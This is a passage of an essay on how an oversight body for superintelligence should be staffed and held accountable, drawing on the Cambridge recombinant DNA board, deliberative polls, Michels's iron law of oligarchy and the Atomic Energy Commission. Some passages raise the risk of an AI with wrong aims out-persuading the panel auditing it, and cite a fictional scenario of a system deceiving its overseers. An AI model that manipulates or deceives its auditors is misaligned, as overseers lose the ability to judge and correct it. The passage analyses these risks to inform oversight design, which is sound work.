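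Company leaders' expertise is hard to judge for a different reason. Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. The leaders may know more because they see systems first. They may also benefit when investors believe them. The panel has tended to underestimate progress, which is some reason to take the leaders seriously, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the warnings reflect knowledge or salesmanship. A conflict of interest therefore does harm even when the expert is honest, because it gives other people less reason to believe her.

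Outside experts can have conflicts of interest too. A safety researcher's grants may depend on donors continuing to worry about AI, and a professor may need a company's computers for her research. These interests are probably weaker than a large shareholding, but a body made up entirely of such people would not be neutral.

Ingham and Wiens's bridge panel can ask people with a financial interest to leave because plenty of other engineers understand bridges. If a panel on the strongest AI systems lost every employee and shareholder of the companies that build them, the remaining members might never have worked with such a system.

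A reasonable compromise would be to question company engineers as witnesses but not let them vote. Voting members could sell their shares, receive good pay and agree not to work for an AI company for several years after leaving. They would still need help from people with recent experience, because a specialist's knowledge of AI can soon go out of date. Lazar and Pascal want a public alternative to private AI research, and it could train such people. But it would need a law giving it access to unreleased systems, because otherwise the companies would decide who got the experience needed to qualify.

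## Whether ordinary citizens can judge technical risks

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether to allow a new kind of genetic research, known as recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Many of the people who understood the research had already taken sides. Five years earlier, a scientist had objected to a colleague's plan to put a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a gut bacterium, fearing that the hybrid might escape and cause a new disease. That experiment never went ahead, but Harvard now wanted a laboratory for similar work in a crowded city.

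Harvard's laboratory would be a P3 under federal guidelines, which ranked laboratories by how securely they contained organisms, from P1, the least secure, to P4. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) includes a recording of the Cambridge city council's hearings, in which Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room don't know their abbreviations. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended the moratorium. It also set up a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to advise the city.

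### Nine residents and a laboratory

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He told the council in a letter that he had rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the hazards and few would come without preconceived views (Sullivan, 1976). He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the partisans to spend their time trying to win over the rest.

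He appointed the city's health commissioner as chair, along with an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental and social policy at Tufts University. The chair gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women to decide (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*).

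The nine weren't quite ordinary citizens. None had experience of biology research, according to Cambridge Day, but two were physicians, two had served on the city council, and Sullivan had picked them all. Krimsky sympathised with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had helped start the controversy. So the case is better evidence about intelligent outsiders than about a random sample of the public.

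The board had to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could ask for laboratory plans and safety reports, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses included federal officials, famous advocates of the research, its critics and laboratory technicians. The members cross-examined both sides. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) says they borrowed a standard from criminal law, asking for safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

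Krimsky later wrote that many of the scientists' assurances relied on analogies and on large extrapolations from little data. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. They could notice these weaknesses without being able to do the experiments themselves.

The board decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead, with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required. Every P3 experiment would have to use a weakened bacterium that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions would have to train their staff, test organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee would need a technician and a member of the community. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make these proposals law.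 The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments more hazardous than P3, created a city committee to oversee the research, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. The health commissioner could also close a laboratory.

### How good was the board's judgement?

Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, as saying that the board had educated itself well and shown sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, but he thought the weakened bacterium was a precaution suited to P4 experiments. He didn't believe that any of the other 12 federally funded sites required it. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who had taken over as chair, replied that using the bacterium added caution without much trouble to researchers.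 The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study.

Some scientists objected to Cambridge's rules. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained to his provost that the city now prohibited work that he wanted to do and the federal guidelines allowed. Harvard scientists saw the episode as an infringement of academic freedom, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978). The rules did delay research, although some of the delay at Harvard came from its own laboratory, still under construction.

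Fifty years later, Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA. This fits the board's view that the research could proceed, but it doesn't show whether the extra precautions were necessary. The geneticist George Church told The Harvard Crimson that people had worried too much about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Park and Thacher, writing in Science for the People's magazine, complained that the board never asked what people would use genetic engineering for or who would gain from it.

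Those questions were outside the board's task, so the criticism applies partly to the people who set that task. A citizens' panel on superintelligence could have the same problem. If a government asked only whether the system might escape, the panel could answer well without considering what the system's owner planned to do with it.

The value of residents' input became clearer in 1980, when the company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge. The city reconvened the board, whose inquiry drew attention to century-old wooden sewer pipes near the site that were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. Then in June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. This was the kind of accident residents had been asking about, although the company said the bacteria weren't dangerous.

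The city was worse at keeping its rules in force. A new ordinance accidentally repealed them in 1978, and by the following spring the oversight committee had lost so many members that it could no longer act. Scheffler found that Biogen helped revive the system because it wanted stable rules before investing. Sullivan then told the committee that its job was "not to obstruct such activity". By then the city badly needed jobs and tax revenue, which gave it a financial interest much like the one Sullivan had distrusted in scientists.

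### Learning, advising and being heeded

The case of the Cambridge board supports three separate claims: that laypeople learned enough to question experts, that they produced rules laboratories could follow, and that the city council acted on those rules. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. The evidence that laypeople learned enough is mostly praise from observers such as Wald and Meselson. The evidence that the rules were workable is better, because laboratories complied and companies later chose to operate in the city. The council acted because it already had the power to regulate public health and had asked for the board's advice.

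A deliberative poll measures changes of opinion more directly. Organisers poll a representative sample, let the participants study the issue and discuss it in small groups, and then poll them again (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*). In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In a forum that Meta ran with the lab in 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, provided the person knew.

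That is a usable recommendation, but it concerns what people want from a chatbot and doesn't show whether they could judge a safety test. A change in opinion between two polls doesn't prove learning either, since a one-sided briefing could also change people's minds. Organisers can test learning with factual questions before and after, but participants might answer those well and still give advice that nobody can implement.

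*Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, is stronger evidence that citizens can give workable advice than that they can learn. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population's age, sex, income and region, submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two lists overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

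So a company could turn public preferences into a working model. But the participants mainly voted on short statements and did not spend weeks questioning witnesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they came to understand AI better. It also had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and democracy, points out that the leading companies still write, interpret and enforce such documents themselves and can rewrite them whenever they like.

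### What a small panel can't settle

As with Landemore's assemblies, whoever chooses a panel's witnesses can influence its answer. Cambridge had an advantage because several Harvard biologists were willing to oppose Harvard's laboratory in public. A panel on superintelligence would depend much more on witnesses from AI laboratories, who could lose their jobs for criticising their employers, so it would probably need a legal right to question them in private. Park and Thacher also warn that Cambridge's method of choosing members can't be relied on elsewhere, because it depended on the attitudes of the officials in charge.

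The board was better at judging how much the evidence could prove than at deciding exactly which precautions were needed. It noticed that scientists were claiming more certainty than their data supported. But when it had to decide how weak a bacterium should be, it borrowed another university's answer, which a leading scientist thought too strict. This only roughly fits the usual division between value judgements and technical ones, because deciding whether an expert has justified a claim involves both.

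A similar panel could reasonably refuse to approve a superintelligence because its makers had tested it only under easy conditions, but it would be much less able to say which new test they should run.

A panel may also fail to persuade people who weren't on it. Revel and Pénigaud note that a deliberative poll estimates what the public *would* think if it had studied the question, which may be quite different from what it thinks now. In 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville, which is next to Cambridge but hadn't been part of its process, met to consider a genetics company's proposed laboratory. One of the company's founders said he would be willing to swallow anything it made, but this didn't reassure the residents, and the company gave up on the site.

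Accountability to voters matters much more when a few hundred people advise on a risk to eight billion. In Cambridge, eight residents made recommendations and an elected council voted on them, so residents who disagreed could vote the councillors out. With a national panel on superintelligence, most of the people at risk would live in other countries and have no such vote.

### Arguing with a more persuasive machine

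AI could make it easier for a panel to question experts. A member could ask a chatbot to explain a technical report, look for contradictions between two witnesses, or suggest what to ask next. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. But the same abilities could be used to win the panel over.

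In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to measure how strong that influence can be. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

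The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best persuaders in every group except the random online workers could win up to £1,000. The table gives the percentage-point change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
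|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a human, at around 50 words every minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time, nearly instantly.

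The AI seems to have won largely by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. At five minutes per claim, checking all 37 would take about three hours, while the conversation took 15 minutes.

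In the fourth experiment, 18 fundraisers competed with an AI to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and both effects on donations had become too small to detect. This is somewhat reassuring about long-run public opinion, but a panel votes once, perhaps on the same afternoon, so its members may not change their minds until after the launch.

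The experiments differ from a citizens' panel in ways that probably favour the AI. Each participant was alone with one persuader, heard no reply from the other side, and couldn't take a week to think about the arguments. Members of the Cambridge board had each other, heard opposing replies, and had time to think. The study also tested opinions about British policy, which people may change more or less easily than their opinion of a safety report. And it compared humans and AI as persuaders, so it doesn't show that engineers would be harder to persuade than other people. The AI's lead over humans was only a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

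Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with the wrong aims could influence the people auditing it. Both a closed panel of experts and an open panel of citizens might be vulnerable to this. Either panel could reduce the danger by requiring the system to answer briefly and in writing, giving an independent team time to check each claim, and hearing from human critics before voting. It's hard to know whether such rules would be enough against a superintelligence, which would presumably be much more persuasive than the models in this study.

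### Advice that shouldn't bind

AI can also help a group work out what its members agree on. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green, Kentucky, area submitted and voted on ideas for its future, and organisers used AI from Google's Jigsaw unit to summarise the ideas. Anyone in the area could join, so the participants weren't a random sample.

An earlier system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, went further and wrote the group's position for it. Each person in a small group gave an opinion on a question about British politics. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the best predicted ranking overall. It then revised the statement in response to members' criticisms. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those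 of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points. This is evidence that AI can help people find common ground, but a group can agree and still be wrong about a technical risk.

Revel and Pénigaud describe researchers' proposals, including one from 2025, to simulate a citizens' assembly instead of holding one, and to use the simulation's conclusions to align powerful AI. No citizen would hear evidence or change their mind, so whatever legitimacy a real assembly has could hardly carry over to the simulation.

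Revel and Pénigaud argue that the results of such systems should guide a decision but never settle it. In their view, a public has no single will that can be measured, and every method gives a somewhat different picture depending on its designers' choices. Suppose a group of 100 people is split into a camp of 60 and a camp of 40. Everyone in the larger camp supports one statement, and nobody in the smaller camp does. A second statement has the support of 33 people in the larger camp and 22 in the smaller one. A simple count picks the first statement, by 60 to 55, while a system that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree picks the second. Both methods are working correctly, so neither result can be treated as what the group really wants.

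They therefore compare these summaries to a compass, which helps people find their way without choosing the route. They also worry that leaders could use a summary to justify a decision they had already made, or that people might gradually stop making such decisions themselves.

Elections depend on design choices too, and we still let them bind us, but voters know what they are voting on and officials can recount the ballots. A person whose opinion goes into a long AI summary may be unable to tell how that opinion affected the result. A sensible rule for an oversight body would be to let members use AI to prepare, but require them to write down their own reasons and vote for themselves.

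Citizens who use AI to help them judge technical risks would still have to decide whose AI to use. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports an experiment in which small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's advice on how to vote. It also asks whether an AI agent would faithfully file a complaint against the company that built it. A panel deciding whether to approve a laboratory's system shouldn't have to rely on that laboratory's chatbot to explain the evidence.

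## Whether a competence requirement justifies a closed body or speeds its closure

An oversight body can reasonably turn away people who can't tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk. But somebody has to write the standard, judge the candidates and decide who gets the training. If the existing members do all of this, they can use the standard to keep out people they don't want to work with. The body may then close, meaning it stops admitting or answering to people outside its own circle.

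Suppose an engineer who wants a superintelligence switched off applies for one of nine seats on the body that oversees it, and the members reject her as unqualified. If their test was accurate, she may have no valid complaint, since Brennan's competence principle would keep unfit people out of such a job. Even Landa and Pevnick, who defend elections, think that, other things being equal, it is desirable to delegate complex decisions to especially competent people.

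Few people object when hospitals reject would-be surgeons who have no medical degree. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan uses this comparison to answer the worry that a voter exam would fail more people from oppressed groups. He says that past oppression may have kept some groups out of medical school, but that the injustice lies in the oppression rather than in requiring a degree. He also argues that an exam becomes less objectionable as the evidence that it tracks competence improves, and that no reasonable person could object to one that indisputably did. By this reasoning, a body could exclude almost everyone and still be legitimate, as long as it excluded only people who would do the job badly.

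The engineer's friends would say instead that a competence requirement speeds closure because it makes exclusion easier to defend. If the members had openly rejected her for her opinions, journalists and judges would have recognised the abuse. "Unqualified" sounds respectable, and outsiders can't easily check it. The members may even believe it, since people who have spent ten years on a project may assume that anyone who calls it reckless hasn't understood it. A body with no entry standard might want to exclude her just as much, but it would have to give a reason that outsiders could judge.

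Both descriptions can be true of the same test. It might measure a skill the job requires, while the members apply it more strictly to critics than to friends.

### How leaders become indispensable

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels tried to explain why organisations that begin with equal members end up under a few leaders. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, in which he was active from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

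*Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Michels's book, describes how hard some early labour organisations tried to control their leaders. The head of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the vote to win office, and written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each would learn enough to take over. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates in rotation or by lot.

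These arrangements broke down as the work got harder. Delegates had to understand law, finance and parliamentary procedure, and they learned much of this in office while the other members were busy with their own jobs. Once a delegate knew things nobody else did, the members couldn't easily replace him. Michels considers this "technical indispensability of leadership" the principal cause of oligarchy. The members still have the right to dismiss their leaders, but he calls the members' supremacy illusory in practice because they fear losing people they can't do without.

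Leaders could exploit that fear by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with ordinary party members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. Michels's iron law of oligarchy holds that organization leads to oligarchy.

An overseer of a superintelligence could become indispensable in the same way. After five years she might be one of only nine people who knew how the system behaved when testers tried to restrict it. A legislature that wanted to dismiss her would have to ask who else could do her job.

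### From writing the test to ignoring critics

An oversight body could close in four steps. This sequence is an inference, though Michels describes something like each step among the socialists of his time.

The members begin by defining competence. They might require three years of hands-on work with the most capable systems, a sensible requirement that also matches their own careers. In Michels's day, the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies wanted the socialist party to hold regular examinations for its parliamentary candidates and party secretaries.

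They then certify their own successors. This is co-optation, in which a body's existing members select its new ones. In several German districts, socialist leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, often without ordinary members noticing. Leaders also claimed a right to refuse newcomers whom the members wanted to promote, saying they had to maintain the party's moral and theoretical level.

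They also control the information that candidates need. The German party opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906 and favored people who already held office. Of the 141 students Michels counts for 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. The school let some new people in, but the party and its unions decided who could try. An oversight body would have much tighter control if nobody could study the system without its permission.

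Finally, the members dismiss their critics as unqualified. Michels says established leaders called their challengers incompetent and presented themselves as the voice of the collective will. Someone who had belonged to the party for eight or ten years could still count as a "young" member.

Each step makes the others easier. The engineer fails the test because she lacks experience, which she can't get without access. When she complains that the test is unfair, the members can reply that people who fail tests often say so. Nobody has to plan this, and every member may sincerely believe the body is only protecting its standards.

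### Why it isn't quite a law

Michels's evidence doesn't show that closure is inevitable. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset objected that Michels had made his conclusion true by definition. Michels treats any separation between leaders and followers as a failure of democracy, so every representative system counts as an oligarchy. Dahl's distinction between delegating authority and alienating it is more useful here, because it depends on whether followers can take their power back.

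The evidence was also narrow. Michels had been active in Marburg, where the party was small and consisted mainly of artisans. Many members were printing workers, who depended on academics for books to print and tended to defer to them. Industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant.

Max Weber, Michels's mentor, questioned whether leaders and members must want different things. The German Social Democratic Party preached revolution but worked for better living conditions, which Michels saw as a betrayal by its leaders. Drochon points out that better living conditions may have been what most members wanted.

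Some organisations have avoided oligarchy for long periods. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and repeatedly replaced each other. Michels acknowledged that members could change their leaders, usually when a rival group was ready to take over. According to Drochon, Michels ends his book by saying that education and competition between elites weaken oligarchy.

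Jacobin, though critical of Michels, accepts that large parties have "at least a tendency" to come under the control of professional officials. Even a tendency justifies precautions, and this one may be unusually strong in the oversight of a superintelligence, because secrecy could prevent outsiders from learning the job and there might be no competing body. People also cannot opt out of the risk of extinction the way a disappointed socialist could leave the party.

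### Nine members who all passed

Co-optation can greatly change a body even if every new member is competent. The following arithmetic is this report's own and uses invented numbers.

Suppose 30 per cent of the people who pass the test disagree with the body's outlook, for example because they think it accepts too much risk. If a lottery fills the nine seats from everyone who passed, there is a 96 per cent chance that the body will include at least one dissenter and a 10 per cent chance that dissenters will hold a majority.

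Now suppose the members choose who joins, and they admit qualified dissenters at a quarter of the normal rate. If 700 people in the pool share the body's outlook and 300 don't, the 300 have the same combined chance as 75 people admitted at the normal rate. Dissenters therefore fill about 75/775, or 9.7 per cent, of the seats on average. The last row of the table shows a different bias, in which the lottery is fair but dissenters were only half as likely as others to get the training.

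| How people get seats | Dissenters' average share | At least one dissenter | Dissenting majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lottery among all who passed | 30% | 96% | 10% |
| Members choose, admitting dissenters at a quarter of the normal rate | 9.7% | 60% | 0.08% |
| Fair lottery, after dissenters get training at half the normal rate | 17.6% | 83% | 1% |

Under co-optation, four in ten bodies would have no dissenters, and about one in 1,300 would have a dissenting majority. Yet all nine members would have passed the same test, so they could truthfully say that everyone on the body was qualified.

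Outsiders would also find the bias hard to prove. A fair lottery produces a body with no more than one dissenter about 20 per cent of the time, so one such body is weak evidence of bias. Five in a row would be very suspicious, since chance would produce them only about once in 3,500 times. But if each body served for five years, critics would have to wait 25 years to see all five.

The last row shows why a lottery among qualified people may not prevent closure. The lottery stops members from picking their friends in the final selection, but it can't correct for what happened during qualification.

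These figures don't show that the dissenters are right. Members might honestly think that people who share their outlook have better judgement. But they are poorly placed to decide this, because they would be using their own outlook to test itself.

### Whether effort is enough to qualify

Estlund worries that unequal voting would put some citizens permanently under the rule of others. Brennan replies that under a good exam system almost anyone could qualify with enough effort, except perhaps people with severe mental disabilities. He imagines companies selling courses for the voter exam, as they already do for university entrance exams.

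This reply works fairly well for an exam on economics, because anyone can borrow a textbook, but it fails if competence depends on access to secret material. Someone who wants to learn how a superintelligence behaves under pressure needs its test results and probably access to the system itself. There are good reasons to restrict both, since a visitor might steal the system or find out how to disable its safeguards. A candidate could therefore study for ten years and still fail because she was denied access, and the people who decide whether to grant it might be the ones she hopes to replace.

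Brennan's condition could still be met if the standard covered only knowledge open to the public, such as statistics, published safety research and experience with weaker systems. Members would study the secret material after they were selected. Members of the US Congress already get access to classified information because of their office, without first passing the background investigation that officials face. But new overseers would need months of training before they could judge a safety test, so the body would have to replace its members a few at a time.

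Brennan admits that even an ordinary voter exam "invites abuse and institutional capture." A ruling party might use it to disenfranchise its opponents, and a badly run exam could lead to worse government than universal suffrage. He also suspects that the countries most in need of a good exam would be the least able to run one. He hopes that citizens would watch the exam closely, because people get angry when someone tries to take away their votes.

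That protection would be weaker for an oversight body. A million people will notice if a government disenfranchises them, but hardly anyone will hear about it if a committee rejects twelve engineers after a private interview, and the engineers may be unable to explain what happened without revealing secrets.

### What an honest exam can't fix

Critics of epistocracy often focus on rigged exams. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, assumes the risk of abuse is limited and asks what would still be wrong. He considers Brennan's proposal for a council chosen by exam, with citizens voting on what the exam covers. He finds this more plausible than taking away people's votes, and notes that candidates wouldn't have to raise money to win a seat.

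Even so, he thinks the council would tend to govern unfairly. Some members might knowingly put their own interests first, because the public couldn't remove them. Others might try to serve everyone but misjudge what people in different circumstances need. They could consult the public, but they would be tempted to trust their own knowledge, since they were chosen for it. Like Kogelmann, he points out that candidates can fake good motives, and he adds that power may change how members behave.

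A larger council would make each vote less decisive, which might reduce the temptation to misuse it. Vandamme answers that this doesn't help against unconscious bias or disciplined coalitions. Another remedy is to make the council accountable to an elected body, but he warns that it would then lose much of the independence that was supposed to be its advantage. That loss seems worth accepting for a council that oversees a superintelligence. Central bankers have kept a good deal of independence even though governments choose them and can rewrite their mandates.

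Vandamme also rejects Brennan's comparison between such a council and a constitutional court. Judges have to justify their rulings by rights the public recognises, while the council could defend any view by claiming to know better. An oversight body would be more like a court if a legislature wrote down the body's purpose and the most risk it could accept, because its members would then have to show that a launch met those terms. Vandamme would be most comfortable with an advisory council, because he expects the danger to grow with the council's power.

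Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, discusses the danger that Vandamme leaves aside, which is that those in power could write the exam so that their own supporters pass. He calls this selection capture. He assumes that one party has sole control of the exam, wants more power and won't cooperate with its rivals. Even then, he argues, capture would be harder than critics suggest. Opponents could challenge the exam in court, as Americans have sometimes successfully challenged electoral districts drawn along racial lines. They could also work out what the exam was likely to cover and teach it to their supporters.

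Gibbons concedes that the courts may refuse to intervene, that the party can write a subtler exam, and that it is easier to select people who already know something than to teach those who don't. He concludes that capture remains a serious problem for epistocracy, but that it isn't clearly worse there than elsewhere. A government could also use limits on misinformation, immigration controls or taxes to weaken its opponents, and few people would give up all three for that reason.

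Neither of his obstacles would do much to protect outsiders from an oversight body that worked in secret, because a judge couldn't assess the fairness of an exam he couldn't see, and nobody could coach candidates for it. His comparison with other institutions is more persuasive. If people build a superintelligence and keep it under human direction, somebody has to direct it. A faction could capture even an elected committee that had no exam, so abolishing the requirement wouldn't remove the temptation. But a faction that captured the overseers of a superintelligence might keep control permanently, whereas voters can often reverse an unfair tax after the next election.

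### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a useful historical test because it controlled both a dangerous technology and the knowledge needed to criticise it. Congress created it in 1946 to take charge of nuclear weapons and research. The president, rather than the commission itself, appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and only one of the first five, Robert Bacher, was a physicist. But the law made most information about producing nuclear weapons and nuclear power secret from the moment anyone discovered it, and the commission decided who could have access.

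The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954. He had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, which in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The case against him relied on his past Communist associations and false statements he had made to security officers, but it also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, and the commission then ruled against him 4–1. The dissenter in each vote was the panel's only scientist. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision, citing a flawed process.

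When a leading expert lost his clearance, he also lost access to the information he needed to advise the government or criticise it effectively. Most of the people who excluded him weren't scientists, so this wasn't a case of experts uniting against him. Their power came from controlling access to information, and whoever controls that access can make almost anyone unqualified. The case also suggests a risk in letting elected officials appoint and dismiss overseers, since they may use that power against an expert whose advice they dislike.

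Congress had its own check on the commission, a joint committee of 18 members who could see its secrets, but the committee became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. From 1954 the commission also had to promote civilian nuclear power while regulating its safety, which gave it a reason to play down bad news.

In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had failed to properly consider the environmental effects of new plants, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it and give regulation to a separate agency. This counts against an iron law, because outsiders still had the legal power to end the arrangement and used it. But the commission had lasted 28 years, and a superintelligence could make its overseers impossible to remove much sooner.

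### Who appoints the bodies that exist now

Several existing bodies have appointment rules that an oversight body might copy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to co-optation, because its trustees elect their successors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees serve one-year terms. Under the rules the company published in 2023, they can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority.

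The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make it easier for them to support a delay. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. So outsiders can overrule the trustees, but these outsiders are investors, who may lose money if the company waits. The public has no vote at either stage.

Two public panels have better appointment rules and much less power. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appoints its 40 members from a list that the secretary-general draws up after an open call for candidates. Members serve three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel summarises evidence but doesn't tell governments what to do.

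The European Commission selects the members of a scientific panel for their technical expertise and independence from AI companies. The panel can formally alert the Commission's AI Office that a model may be dangerous, but the Commission decides how to respond. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, so voters have some very indirect control. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model and to appoint panel members to evaluate it. Experts can therefore gain some experience of powerful systems without a company's invitation.

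The EU panel shows that a body can have a real competence requirement without letting members apply it to their own successors. It is weaker evidence about a body with power over a superintelligence, because governments and companies would compete much harder for its seats.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes such a body, a committee of company leaders and government officials that takes charge of the leading AI project and votes 6–4 on whether to keep using a system that may be deceiving them. In one ending, the committee controls superintelligent systems, and everyone else's future depends heavily on what its members decide. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it. The members get their seats through their jobs, not by passing an exam, so abolishing a competence requirement wouldn't open a committee like this one.

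### When a requirement could be legitimate

The four steps of closure suggest four conditions under which a competence requirement could help make an oversight body legitimate. These conditions are this report's own inference, and they assume that the test measures something the job needs. They apply mainly to members who judge safety, because technical skill doesn't give anyone a special right to choose the system's goals.

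People outside the oversight body should set its competence standard. A legislature could do this after hearing from experts who disagree, including some who have failed to win a seat. Legislators might write a poor standard because they know less than the body's members, so the members should be able to advise them publicly but not have the final say. One useful check is whether the standard would admit a well-informed candidate whom every member disliked.

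The means of qualifying should be open. That requires a published syllabus, paid training for people who can't afford to take a year off, and access to powerful systems, which members must not be able to deny to their critics. But openness would let more people learn dangerous secrets. If each person with access had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 2 per cent with 20 people and 18 per cent with 200. It would therefore be safer to teach most of the material on weaker systems and give full access only to members and a modest number of trained reserves.

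A rejected candidate should get written reasons and be able to appeal to the same outside reviewer who checks the body's decisions for carelessness. The reviewer should also look for patterns, such as qualified critics failing the interview four times as often as qualified supporters. The reviewer might learn very little from a single rejection, but could find a bias in the records of several hundred candidates long before anyone had seen five successive bodies. The reviewer could also hear complaints about how the body treats the public.

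People outside the oversight body should be able to dismiss its members. *Epistocracy and Public Interests* argues that governments have to consider the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power, though it concedes that they do so imperfectly. By the same reasoning, overseers will probably pay most attention to whoever can remove them. If only shareholders can, the overseers have a reason to protect shareholders. The power of dismissal should therefore belong to people who answer to the public, and they should have to publish their reasons, to make it harder to punish an honest expert for unwelcome advice.

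No existing institution could fully meet this last condition for the whole world, since even in the UN General Assembly many governments don't answer to their own citizens. Giving several countries the right to appoint and remove some of the oversight body's members would be an improvement, but many people would still have no say.

A body that met all four conditions could still be small, meet in private and consist entirely of experts. It wouldn't be closed, because outsiders could join it, challenge it and replace its members. If the members control the standard and nobody else can remove them, an accurate test may still show that they are good at reading safety reports, but it doesn't justify imposing their decisions on people who had no part in choosing them.

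The right to dismiss the body's members would also be of little use if nobody else could do their jobs. Michels thought party members' right to dismiss their leaders was illusory for this reason. A legislature could prevent this dependence by keeping a reserve of trained people outside the body and replacing two or three members every year, even when they had done well.
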